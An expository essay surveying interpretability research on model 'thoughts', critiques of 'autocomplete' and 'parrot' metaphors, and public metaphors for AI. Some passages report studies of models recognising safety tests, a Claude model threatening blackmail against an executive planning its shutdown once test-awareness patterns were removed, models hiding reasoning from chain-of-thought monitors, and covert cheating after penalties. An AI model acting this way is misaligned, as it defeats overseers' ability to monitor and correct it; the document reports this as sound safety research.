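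A close match proves that the description contains enough information to rebuild much of the vector, but not that the description is true. Suppose a model has only two possible vectors, (1, 0) for texts about chess and (0, 1) for texts about whales. A verbalizer that writes "whales" for chess and "chess" for whales can still get a perfect score if the reconstructor has learned the same swapped code, which can happen because the two train together.

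Something similar can happen in a real model. Before the main training, developers give the verbalizer examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers replaced these guesses for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with entirely implausible ones. The resulting tool rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Less drastic changes to the guesses did less harm.

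In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their tool's training target is reconstruction. They tested separately whether its descriptions were informative, and report that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In one of the better tests, researchers knew the right answer because they had trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motivation. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An investigator who could use the descriptions, but not the training data that had caused the habits, found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, the investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools. So the descriptions can reveal something true about a model, though the investigator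 still failed in most attempts.

Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude had recognised a safety test without saying so. In tests of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, 16% of the descriptions suggested that it had, compared with 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The difference makes it unlikely that the verbalizer writes about tests regardless of its input. But activations that contain the information "this looks like a test" do not by themselves amount to a belief that it is one. A close match also does not show whether the model used that information.

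Anthropic reports similar limits. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can't check an invented thought against the original text as they can an invented quotation, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on a whole conversation would take too much compute.

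### A theory of consciousness as a guide

Two months later, Anthropic published research that borrowed more from the study of the mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) started from global workspace theory, which explains how some of what the brain processes becomes conscious. In this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, where all those systems can use it.

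People can usually put such information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that would make a model likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it wasn't about to say it. For each layer, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here h_ℓ is a token's vector in the residual stream at layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that measures how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects that depend on a particular context. Combining this average with the matrix that produces the model's token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

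Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns built from a few of these directions. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. This change is much stronger evidence that the pattern helps produce the answer than a description of the same vector would be.

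The theory also predicts that many processes can use the same information. In one test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's J-space while Claude was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the right ones for China. In another, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Claude seems to use the J-space to answer questions about the language, but not to write in that language.

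When Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet it had much more effect on Claude's answers. They asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in another item. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the J-space part, and in 5% when they changed only the rest. When they removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

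Global workspace theory worked here as a theory-building metaphor in Boyd's sense, since it suggested where to look and what to test next. The comparison is weaker at the level of mechanism. In the brain, signals circulate in loops to keep information in the workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers. The researchers also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems.

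The method also misses any concept that has no single-token name. It lists words without showing how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether or not the model had connected them.

### What the paper claimed and what readers heard

The claim about consciousness depends on a distinction the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide actions. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Gurnee and colleagues present evidence about access and take no position on how it relates to experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for the public, says the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences.

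A week later, *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI website Hugging Face, remarked that "this time the headlines say they found consciousness!" The law firm Paul, Weiss was more careful and put a question mark in the title of its podcast, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*. But even a precondition is more than Gurnee and colleagues claim, since they write that the features they found may be neither necessary nor sufficient for experience.

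The public account may have encouraged the stronger reading. Alongside the disclaimer, Anthropic writes about "how Claude's mind works" and says Claude has "privately noticed" that a test is staged. Readers who meet this language first could easily take the disclaimer for a formality, though nobody seems to have tested whether they did.

Some experts think the result is evidence of consciousness. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains three responses that Anthropic invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. On that view, a machine with a workspace has at least part of what consciousness requires. They find many of the ingredients in Claude, but also list large differences, including that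 Claude has no body and no lasting memories of its own past.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside a language model. They remain highly uncertain whether the model has experiences, because experience might require living cells or a body. The researchers also question the word "workspace". They think the paper shows that some information in the model is specially available for reasoning and report, but they want more evidence that this information forms a single connected stream.

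Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind reproduced the main results on another company's model, avoids the theory and calls the J-space an approximation of the model's "working memory". He argues that any network solving a problem in several steps must store the results of earlier steps somewhere. He says the paper did little to change his mind about consciousness.

The three responses largely agree on the experiments. They differ on whether anything remains to explain once a system has access to its own information, a question philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed. A headline that says researchers found consciousness in Claude treats that question as settled.

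### Asking a model about an added concept

If activations are thoughts, a model might be able to notice them, as people can often say what is on their mind. But a model trained on human writing can also learn to report thoughts without examining its activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to distinguish such reports from actual introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

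He first made a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its residual stream and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it named the word. Without this rule, the model might have generated text about bread first and then used that text to identify the word.

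With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of Claude never claimed to have detected one, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained a small model to detect injections lasting only one token.

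| Study | Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Rivera | 7-billion-weight model, before training | 0.4% | – | 6.7% |
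| Rivera | The same model, after training | 85% | – | 0% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and leave out incoherent answers. Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When the models did name the right concept, they may have done so because the injected vector was still making them more likely to mention it.

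The control questions also give a reason for caution. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same setting, so an effect remained. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

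Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied any injection even though its middle layers showed clear signs of one. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training also affects detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had been trained to be. A later version of the paper also rules out the simplest explanation, that a single direction in the activations accounts for the effect.

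When Gurnee and colleagues injected a J-space pattern while Claude was reading the question, Claude named the right concept in most trials. This seems to contradict the idea that models only guess, but the researchers had already written the start of Claude's answer, in which it claimed to have detected a thought. Their test therefore measured naming more than noticing, and they used different vectors.

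People make similar mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. So the accuracy of a report doesn't show whether there was a thought to report. People can be wrong about thoughts they did have, and a smoke detector reliably signals its own state without having any thoughts.

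The phrase "injected thought" makes the result sound more familiar than it is. The researchers add a fixed list of numbers, often to every token for the rest of the conversation. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) puts "thoughts" in quotation marks when it describes the injections, but not in its headline. The headline's wording presupposes that models have thoughts and leaves open only whether they know them.

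### The text before the answer

A model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation, because the model can compute "spider" without writing it and can write a step that doesn't affect the answer. Developers found that models solve more problems when they write out steps first, a practice called chain of thought. They then trained models to do this at length by rewarding correct final answers.

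In a 2025 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking" and prefer the term "intermediate tokens". They note that the training behind this text usually rewards the answer and not the steps. The text resembles a person's written reasoning because the model learned from people's writing, and phrases such as "wait" or "aha" needn't mark a change in the computation. A user who believes the text shows how the model reached its answer may trust a wrong answer because the steps look careful.

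Their main evidence comes from mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch to write out the steps of a standard path-finding algorithm and then give a path. A program could check every step, which it can't do for reasoning written in ordinary English. The models often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. They then trained other models on steps that belonged to different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

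So reasoning steps don't have to be correct to help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that specially trained transformers could solve two hard problems when they wrote rows of dots before answering, but not when they had to answer immediately. Extra tokens give a model more vectors to compute with, even if the tokens mean nothing.

Written steps can still matter, though. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone shuffles them hundreds of times. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to work out where the ball ends up, and under a standard assumption in computer science, no fixed number is enough for shuffles of every length. If the model writes down the positions after each move, it only has to work out one move at a time. Dots wouldn't help in this way, because a dot can't record where the ball is. Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer can extend its reasoning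 beyond its number of layers only by writing tokens and reading them back.

Steps from another maze can't contain the working for this one either, so the models in those experiments must have found the path in their activations. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a problem is too long to solve that way.

The same distinction helps explain other conflicting results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. But a model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, responded in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints too complicated to follow without writing. The models'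 text then nearly always showed that they were using the hints.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Google DeepMind, 2025) found that on tasks that required written steps, models could hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. Such training is a real risk. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

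Both sides can therefore be right. Kambhampati and colleagues show that readable steps aren't necessarily the cause of a correct answer. Their critics show that on hard enough tasks, some necessary information has to pass through the text. People can usually read that information in today's models, but the argument about layers doesn't require it to be in plain English.

### Which parts of "thought" have support

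| Finding | Content | Causal role | Endorsement | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions that rebuild activations | Some support | Not shown by a match | Not shown | Not shown |
| Swapping J-space patterns | Strong support | Strong support | Weak support | Depends on the theory of consciousness |
| Detecting injected concepts | Weak support, since models often name the wrong one | Some support | Weak support | Not shown |
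| Maze answers after invalid steps | Evidence against taking the steps literally | Correct steps not required | Not shown | Not shown |
| Written steps on tasks that need them | Strong support | Strong support | Not shown | Not shown |

Endorsement is the easiest of the four to overlook. If the pattern for "fake" appears while Claude reads an email, a reader can't tell from a list of words whether Claude judged the email to be fake or the email only raised the subject.

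Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a message from a user who mentioned a dose of medicine without seeming to realise it was dangerous. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the activation pattern for "WARNING" appeared only when it began its reply. After that training, the pattern appeared while the model was still reading the message. A pattern that appears this early looks more like the assistant's own assessment than a prediction of what the user will say next.

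In the other experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for saying it. The activations therefore affected which words Claude treated as its own. Treating a word as one's own is part of what people mean by endorsing a thought, although it is much less than believing a claim.

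### The case for saying "thought"

A word can be worth using even if only some of what it suggests is true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that the system will work as designed, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent and predict what it will do from what it should believe and want. Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

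The stance has produced useful predictions about language models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that give it a chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, and it never does. Its J-space contains "fake" and "fictional" early on. Someone who says "it suspects a test" would predict that Claude might behave worse without that suspicion. When researchers removed the patterns related to testing, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Removing them may have had other effects too, but someone who described the patterns only as "intermediate computation" would have had little reason to try the experiment.

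Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons with things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change what it does even without that request. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on such reflections. On a test of whether it would admit that an agent had faked its results, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the patterns that the training had added raised the score to 0.22.

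The stance works less well in other cases. Someone who took Qwen's statements about having hands as beliefs would expect it to act on them in other conversations, but Qwen made them while researchers were adding a vector to its activations. A rational agent with the same beliefs as the maze models wouldn't have reached the right path by following the steps they wrote. An observer can speak of thoughts in one case and not in another, which is harder for someone who has already decided that the system is a mind.

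Block raised a more general objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. Its behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person's, yet Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on how it behaves. A transformer is too small to store that many replies, and the spider experiment shows one way it works differently. Block's machine would look up its answer to the question about the animal that spins webs, with no intermediate step at which a researcher could replace the spider with an ant.

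## Do "autocomplete" and "parrot" give the right idea of what models can do?

People who object to calling activations "thoughts" often prefer deflating descriptions of a language model, such as "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrot" or "blurry JPEG of the web". Each is partly right about how models work. But people have also used these phrases to predict what models can't do, and many of those predictions have failed.

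### What the phrases first meant

Autocomplete on a phone suggests the next word of a message. Developers first train language models to do a similar job on an enormous amount of text. "Autocomplete" accurately describes this first stage of training and the form of the output. It also correctly implies that a model can continue a text plausibly whether or not the result is true.

The parrot metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were getting too big. They wrote mostly about energy use, training data, research priorities and harm to people. The phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance, appears in a passage about how readers interpret text. People understand each other partly by working out what the other person believes and intends, and they do this even with text that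 nobody meant anything by, so a model's output can seem more coherent than it is. Bender and colleagues wrote that the model itself stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared chatbots to a photocopier. In 2013, a German company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13 because the machine saved space by storing similar-looking patches only once. Chiang argued that a chatbot similarly keeps the gist of the web and fills the gaps with plausible text. The metaphor explains well why invented facts are hard to spot, since the wrong labels were as sharp as the right ones. It is less accurate about quotations, because models can repeat some widely copied passages word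 for word, while Chiang wrote that a user would never get an exact match.

### How a description became a limit

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that phrases like "autocomplete" and "parrot" become folk theories when people detach them from their original arguments. People take one real feature of a model, such as next-token training, and treat it as an account of everything the model is or could become. Lin says that experts do this too, and can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one.

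The original texts gave readers more reason for low expectations than Lin suggests. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that models succeed only at tasks they can approach by manipulating the form of language. Chiang concluded from GPT-3's poor arithmetic that it had only a superficial approximation of the subject. But this evidence concerned the models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-3, so it can't establish the limits of every later model.

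Training a model only to predict the next word doesn't show that it can't calculate, plan or discover anything, though people often argue this way instead of using that evidence. The training objective determines which outputs score better, but it leaves open what computation the network uses to produce them. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction and still produced people who can do algebra.

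### Completing a multiplication

Suppose a web page contains "347 × 86 = 29,842", and a model has to predict what comes after the equals sign. If the model gives the correct continuation a probability of p, training assigns a penalty of

$$-\log_2 p$$

The table compares three predictors. Each spreads its probability evenly over the answers it can't rule out.

| What the predictor has learned | Possible answers | Penalty |
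|---|---|---|
| The answer has five digits | 90,000 | 16.5 |
| It is between 29,000 and 30,999 and ends in 2 | 200 | 7.6 |
| How to multiply | 1 | 0 |

A model could memorise this particular answer, but there are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers to multiply, so it can only do well on new examples by calculating. Training on prediction therefore rewards a network for multiplying, if it can learn to.

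Predicting a text can even be harder than writing it. An author can multiply 2, 43 and 347 and then write "29,842 = 2 × 43 × 347". To predict what follows "29,842 =", a model has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying them when the numbers are large.

Chiang makes a version of this argument himself. He writes that the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He thought GPT-3 had failed to work out those rules. It added and subtracted two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1.

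His example shows that an objective can reward an ability without producing it. The network may be too small to learn it, or training may produce a rougher method instead. Prediction also rewards matching what people wrote even when it is false, so the best predictor of a struggling pupil's homework would get some sums wrong.

### Addition without a sum on the page

Whether a model calculates depends on what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They could then trace which features contributed to an answer and draw a diagram of the steps. Because the diagram describes the second network, they treated it as a hypothesis about the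 original model and tested it by changing features in that model.

For "36+59", the diagram has two main routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. A model could have memorised the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the right answer alone would be weak evidence of calculation. The routes are better evidence, although the second does use a small memorised table of one-digit sums, as people do.

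The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text where nobody had written a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had done the addition that connects the volume to the year in order to complete the reference.

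When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described a different method, adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but to add in some other way.

### Texas and a rabbit

The same method showed Claude combining two facts. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active, which wouldn't be necessary if it were only repeating words that often appear together. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The diagram also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a learned association and a two-step inference both contributed.

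"Autocomplete" also suggests that a model picks each word without preparing for later ones. Anthropic says its researchers expected Claude to write rhymes with little forethought. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

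Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the finding contradicted a view of models as merely "sophisticated autocomplete machines". Claude still produced one token at a time, so the phrase correctly described its output, but it was wrong about how Claude prepared that output.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The tool may have missed them in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. The tool also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain how the model arrived at them.

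Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in models whose weights are public. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused that word and also shaped the words before it. Finding a future word in the activations isn't enough, since someone could predict the next numbers of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 even if it had no plan. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to have "accountant" ready in order to choose "an" over "a". A Qwen-3 model with 14 billion weights got over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When the models wrote couplets, they often chose a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead.

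Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report much broader success in *What's the plan?*. In each of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, they calculated the average difference between activations for two rhymes, then added it to the activations at the end of the first line. In one model, this changed the middle of the next line as well as the rhyme, from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

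But in *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) could not find a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin says this limits the original finding but does not refute it, since the models were far smaller than Claude.

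These results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues also changed the last word of the first line, which worked consistently. A model may store the rhyme at that word and refer back to it while writing, in which case changing only the line break would have little effect. There is good evidence that some models prepare for a later word, but weaker evidence that they plan whole lines as Claude did.

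Maar and colleagues also mention a more careful argument for low expectations, based on the network's design instead of its training objective. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. But choosing a rhyme needs little computation, and on harder problems a model can write out its steps, as with the shuffled cups.

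### Proofs that were not on the web

Expectations of what AI could do in research changed quickly. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help someone who was stuck on a proof but "almost certainly" couldn't write a whole research paper correctly and well (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Fourteen months later, an AI model supplied the main ideas for solving a famous problem about networks. Suppose an engineer has to connect a group of villages, and each possible cable has a price. The cheapest set of cables that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method whose average running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables, but it relied on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a method could be as fast without random choices.

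Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, proved that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

In other papers, people and models shared the work differently. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. A human researcher had found a limit on the number of measurements needed to confirm such a cut in networks where every point connects to every other. GPT-6 Astra then found a limit of the same size for networks in general. For *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), models helped with some of the proofs and the writing. Aaronson's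 *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists further results from an internal OpenAI model, which solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Anyone who took "autocomplete" to mean that models could only finish familiar sentences would not have expected these results. Neither would anyone who took the blurry JPEG to mean that a model can only rephrase what is already on the web, because the web did not contain a proof.

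Many human proofs recombine known techniques, and the new proofs may do the same, as a defender of either phrase could reply. But if "recombining" includes solving a problem that experts had left open for decades, the word no longer implies much about what a model can't do.

These successes don't show that models are equally good at everything. Lin points out that AI systems find new things most easily when a program or a clear rule can check each attempt. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such checking, unlike a business plan or a eulogy.

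### What the proofs leave untouched

Bender and colleagues argued that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to what the words refer to and no intention to communicate. A proof is a weak test of this claim, because a computer can check a fully formal proof by following rules about symbols, without knowing what the symbols stand for. Someone could accept every result above and still hold that the model means nothing by its words. But the results do show that a model can do far more by manipulating form than the word "parrot" suggests.

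Changes in training pose a stronger challenge to the argument. Many models now learn from images as well as text, and from whether the programs they write work, so they no longer learn from linguistic form alone. Whether images and working programs are enough to give words meaning is a philosophical question that a mathematical proof can't settle.

The claims about data don't depend on how able a model is. Bender and colleagues objected to the assumption that a huge collection of text must represent everyone. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters can narrow the range of writers further. One widely used collection dropped every page that contained a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, which would also have removed pages written by and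 for gay and transgender people. Even a model that can prove theorems may have learned from a skewed record of what people think. Developers might correct for this, but researchers would have to measure the correction separately from the model's abilities.

More capable models could make some of the social harms worse. Bender and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They worried that fluent text hides such errors from people who can't read the original, and better models write more fluently. They also worried that nobody would be accountable for what a model wrote. Courts have begun to decide who is accountable in particular cases. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might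 be responsible for itself.

They also feared that the effort going into ever larger models might be leading researchers "down the garden path", away from machines that understand language. This concern has held up less well. Larger models have brought progress toward machines that can do difficult intellectual work, though it is still an open question whether they have brought progress toward understanding in Bender and colleagues' sense.

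### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin's taxonomy covers both optimistic and dismissive mistakes. It is based on four distinctions: between a model's initial training and the finished product, between the probabilities the model has learned and a single output, between three places where a product can store information, and between being good at a task and being an agent.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
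|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or parrots | Their first training is next-token prediction | That training and the finished product |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn probabilities from a vast amount of text | Those probabilities and a single output |
| They only memorise their training data | They can repeat some passages exactly | Weights, current input and outside storage |
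| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed during use, but products can save notes | Weights, current input and outside storage |
| Later training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do add separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters around them |
| They think like people, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

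The same model can perform very differently in different products. Lin describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher at diagnosis than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the doctors without it, a difference that could have been chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Doctors scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

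Chiang's JPEG metaphor compares a chatbot to an image program that fills in a missing pixel with the average of its neighbours, but a chatbot doesn't average words this way. Unlike colours, "heads" and "tails" have no average. A model predicting a coin toss can give each word a probability of 50%, and the software then picks one. Bland answers often come from settings that favour the likeliest words, or from training that rewards cautious answers, and developers can change both.

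Lin's fourth distinction is more disputed than the others. Lin's paper states as part of its basic model that today's systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness. Many researchers agree, but the experts Anthropic invited to comment on its workspace paper did not treat the question as settled. One can separate competence from agency without assuming that models have only competence.

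Lin also applies the taxonomy to the rules that academic publishers set for authors. In April 2026, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both had policies describing language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system has completely or not at all, and would rather ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them. The claim is also unnecessary, because a journal can require people to check their sources and answer for their mistakes without saying what a model can do. Such a rule would not need rewriting each time models gained a new ability.

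## Do descriptions of AI change what the public believes?

Researchers and critics chose "autocomplete" and "parrot" to make a point about language models, but most people have to find their own comparisons. Surveys can show which comparisons they find, and experiments can test whether someone else's description changes what they believe.

### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors from about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, but told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. They disabled copying and pasting and removed answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 valid metaphors.

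To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings got similar vectors. A clustering program then found 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". About 90% of the answers fitted one of the 20 metaphors.

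The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. Autocomplete and markets are not among the 20 metaphors, though a few of the answers that named an animal (2%) may have been "parrot".

Search engines and libraries, which both help people find stored information, together made up 14% of the answers. In the 2025 poll about how AI answers questions, 45% chose the database. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but someone who picks "database" from a list of four options may not normally think of AI that way.

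Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. Cheng and her colleagues also scored every answer. They used the AnthroScore program to decide whether a human pronoun would fit the AI better than "it", and the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. For warmth, they calculated

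$$\text{warmth}(m) = \cos\left(e(m),\; \bar{e}_{\text{warm}} - \bar{e}_{\text{cold}}\right)$$

Here e(m) is the vector for a metaphor, and the other two terms are the average vectors for words that people associate with warmth and with coldness. The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, from −1 to 1. Average warmth rose by 41%, while competence, scored the same way, fell by 8%. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a blog post surveying research on the subject, takes this to mean that people are humanising AI without necessarily thinking it more capable.

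The warmth scores are less impressive than they sound. In the paper's own examples, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" have positive warmth scores, while "Like an imaginary friend" has a negative one. Percentage changes can also mislead on a scale with zero in the middle. A rise from 0.10 to 0.141 would be a 41% increase but only about 2% of the scale.

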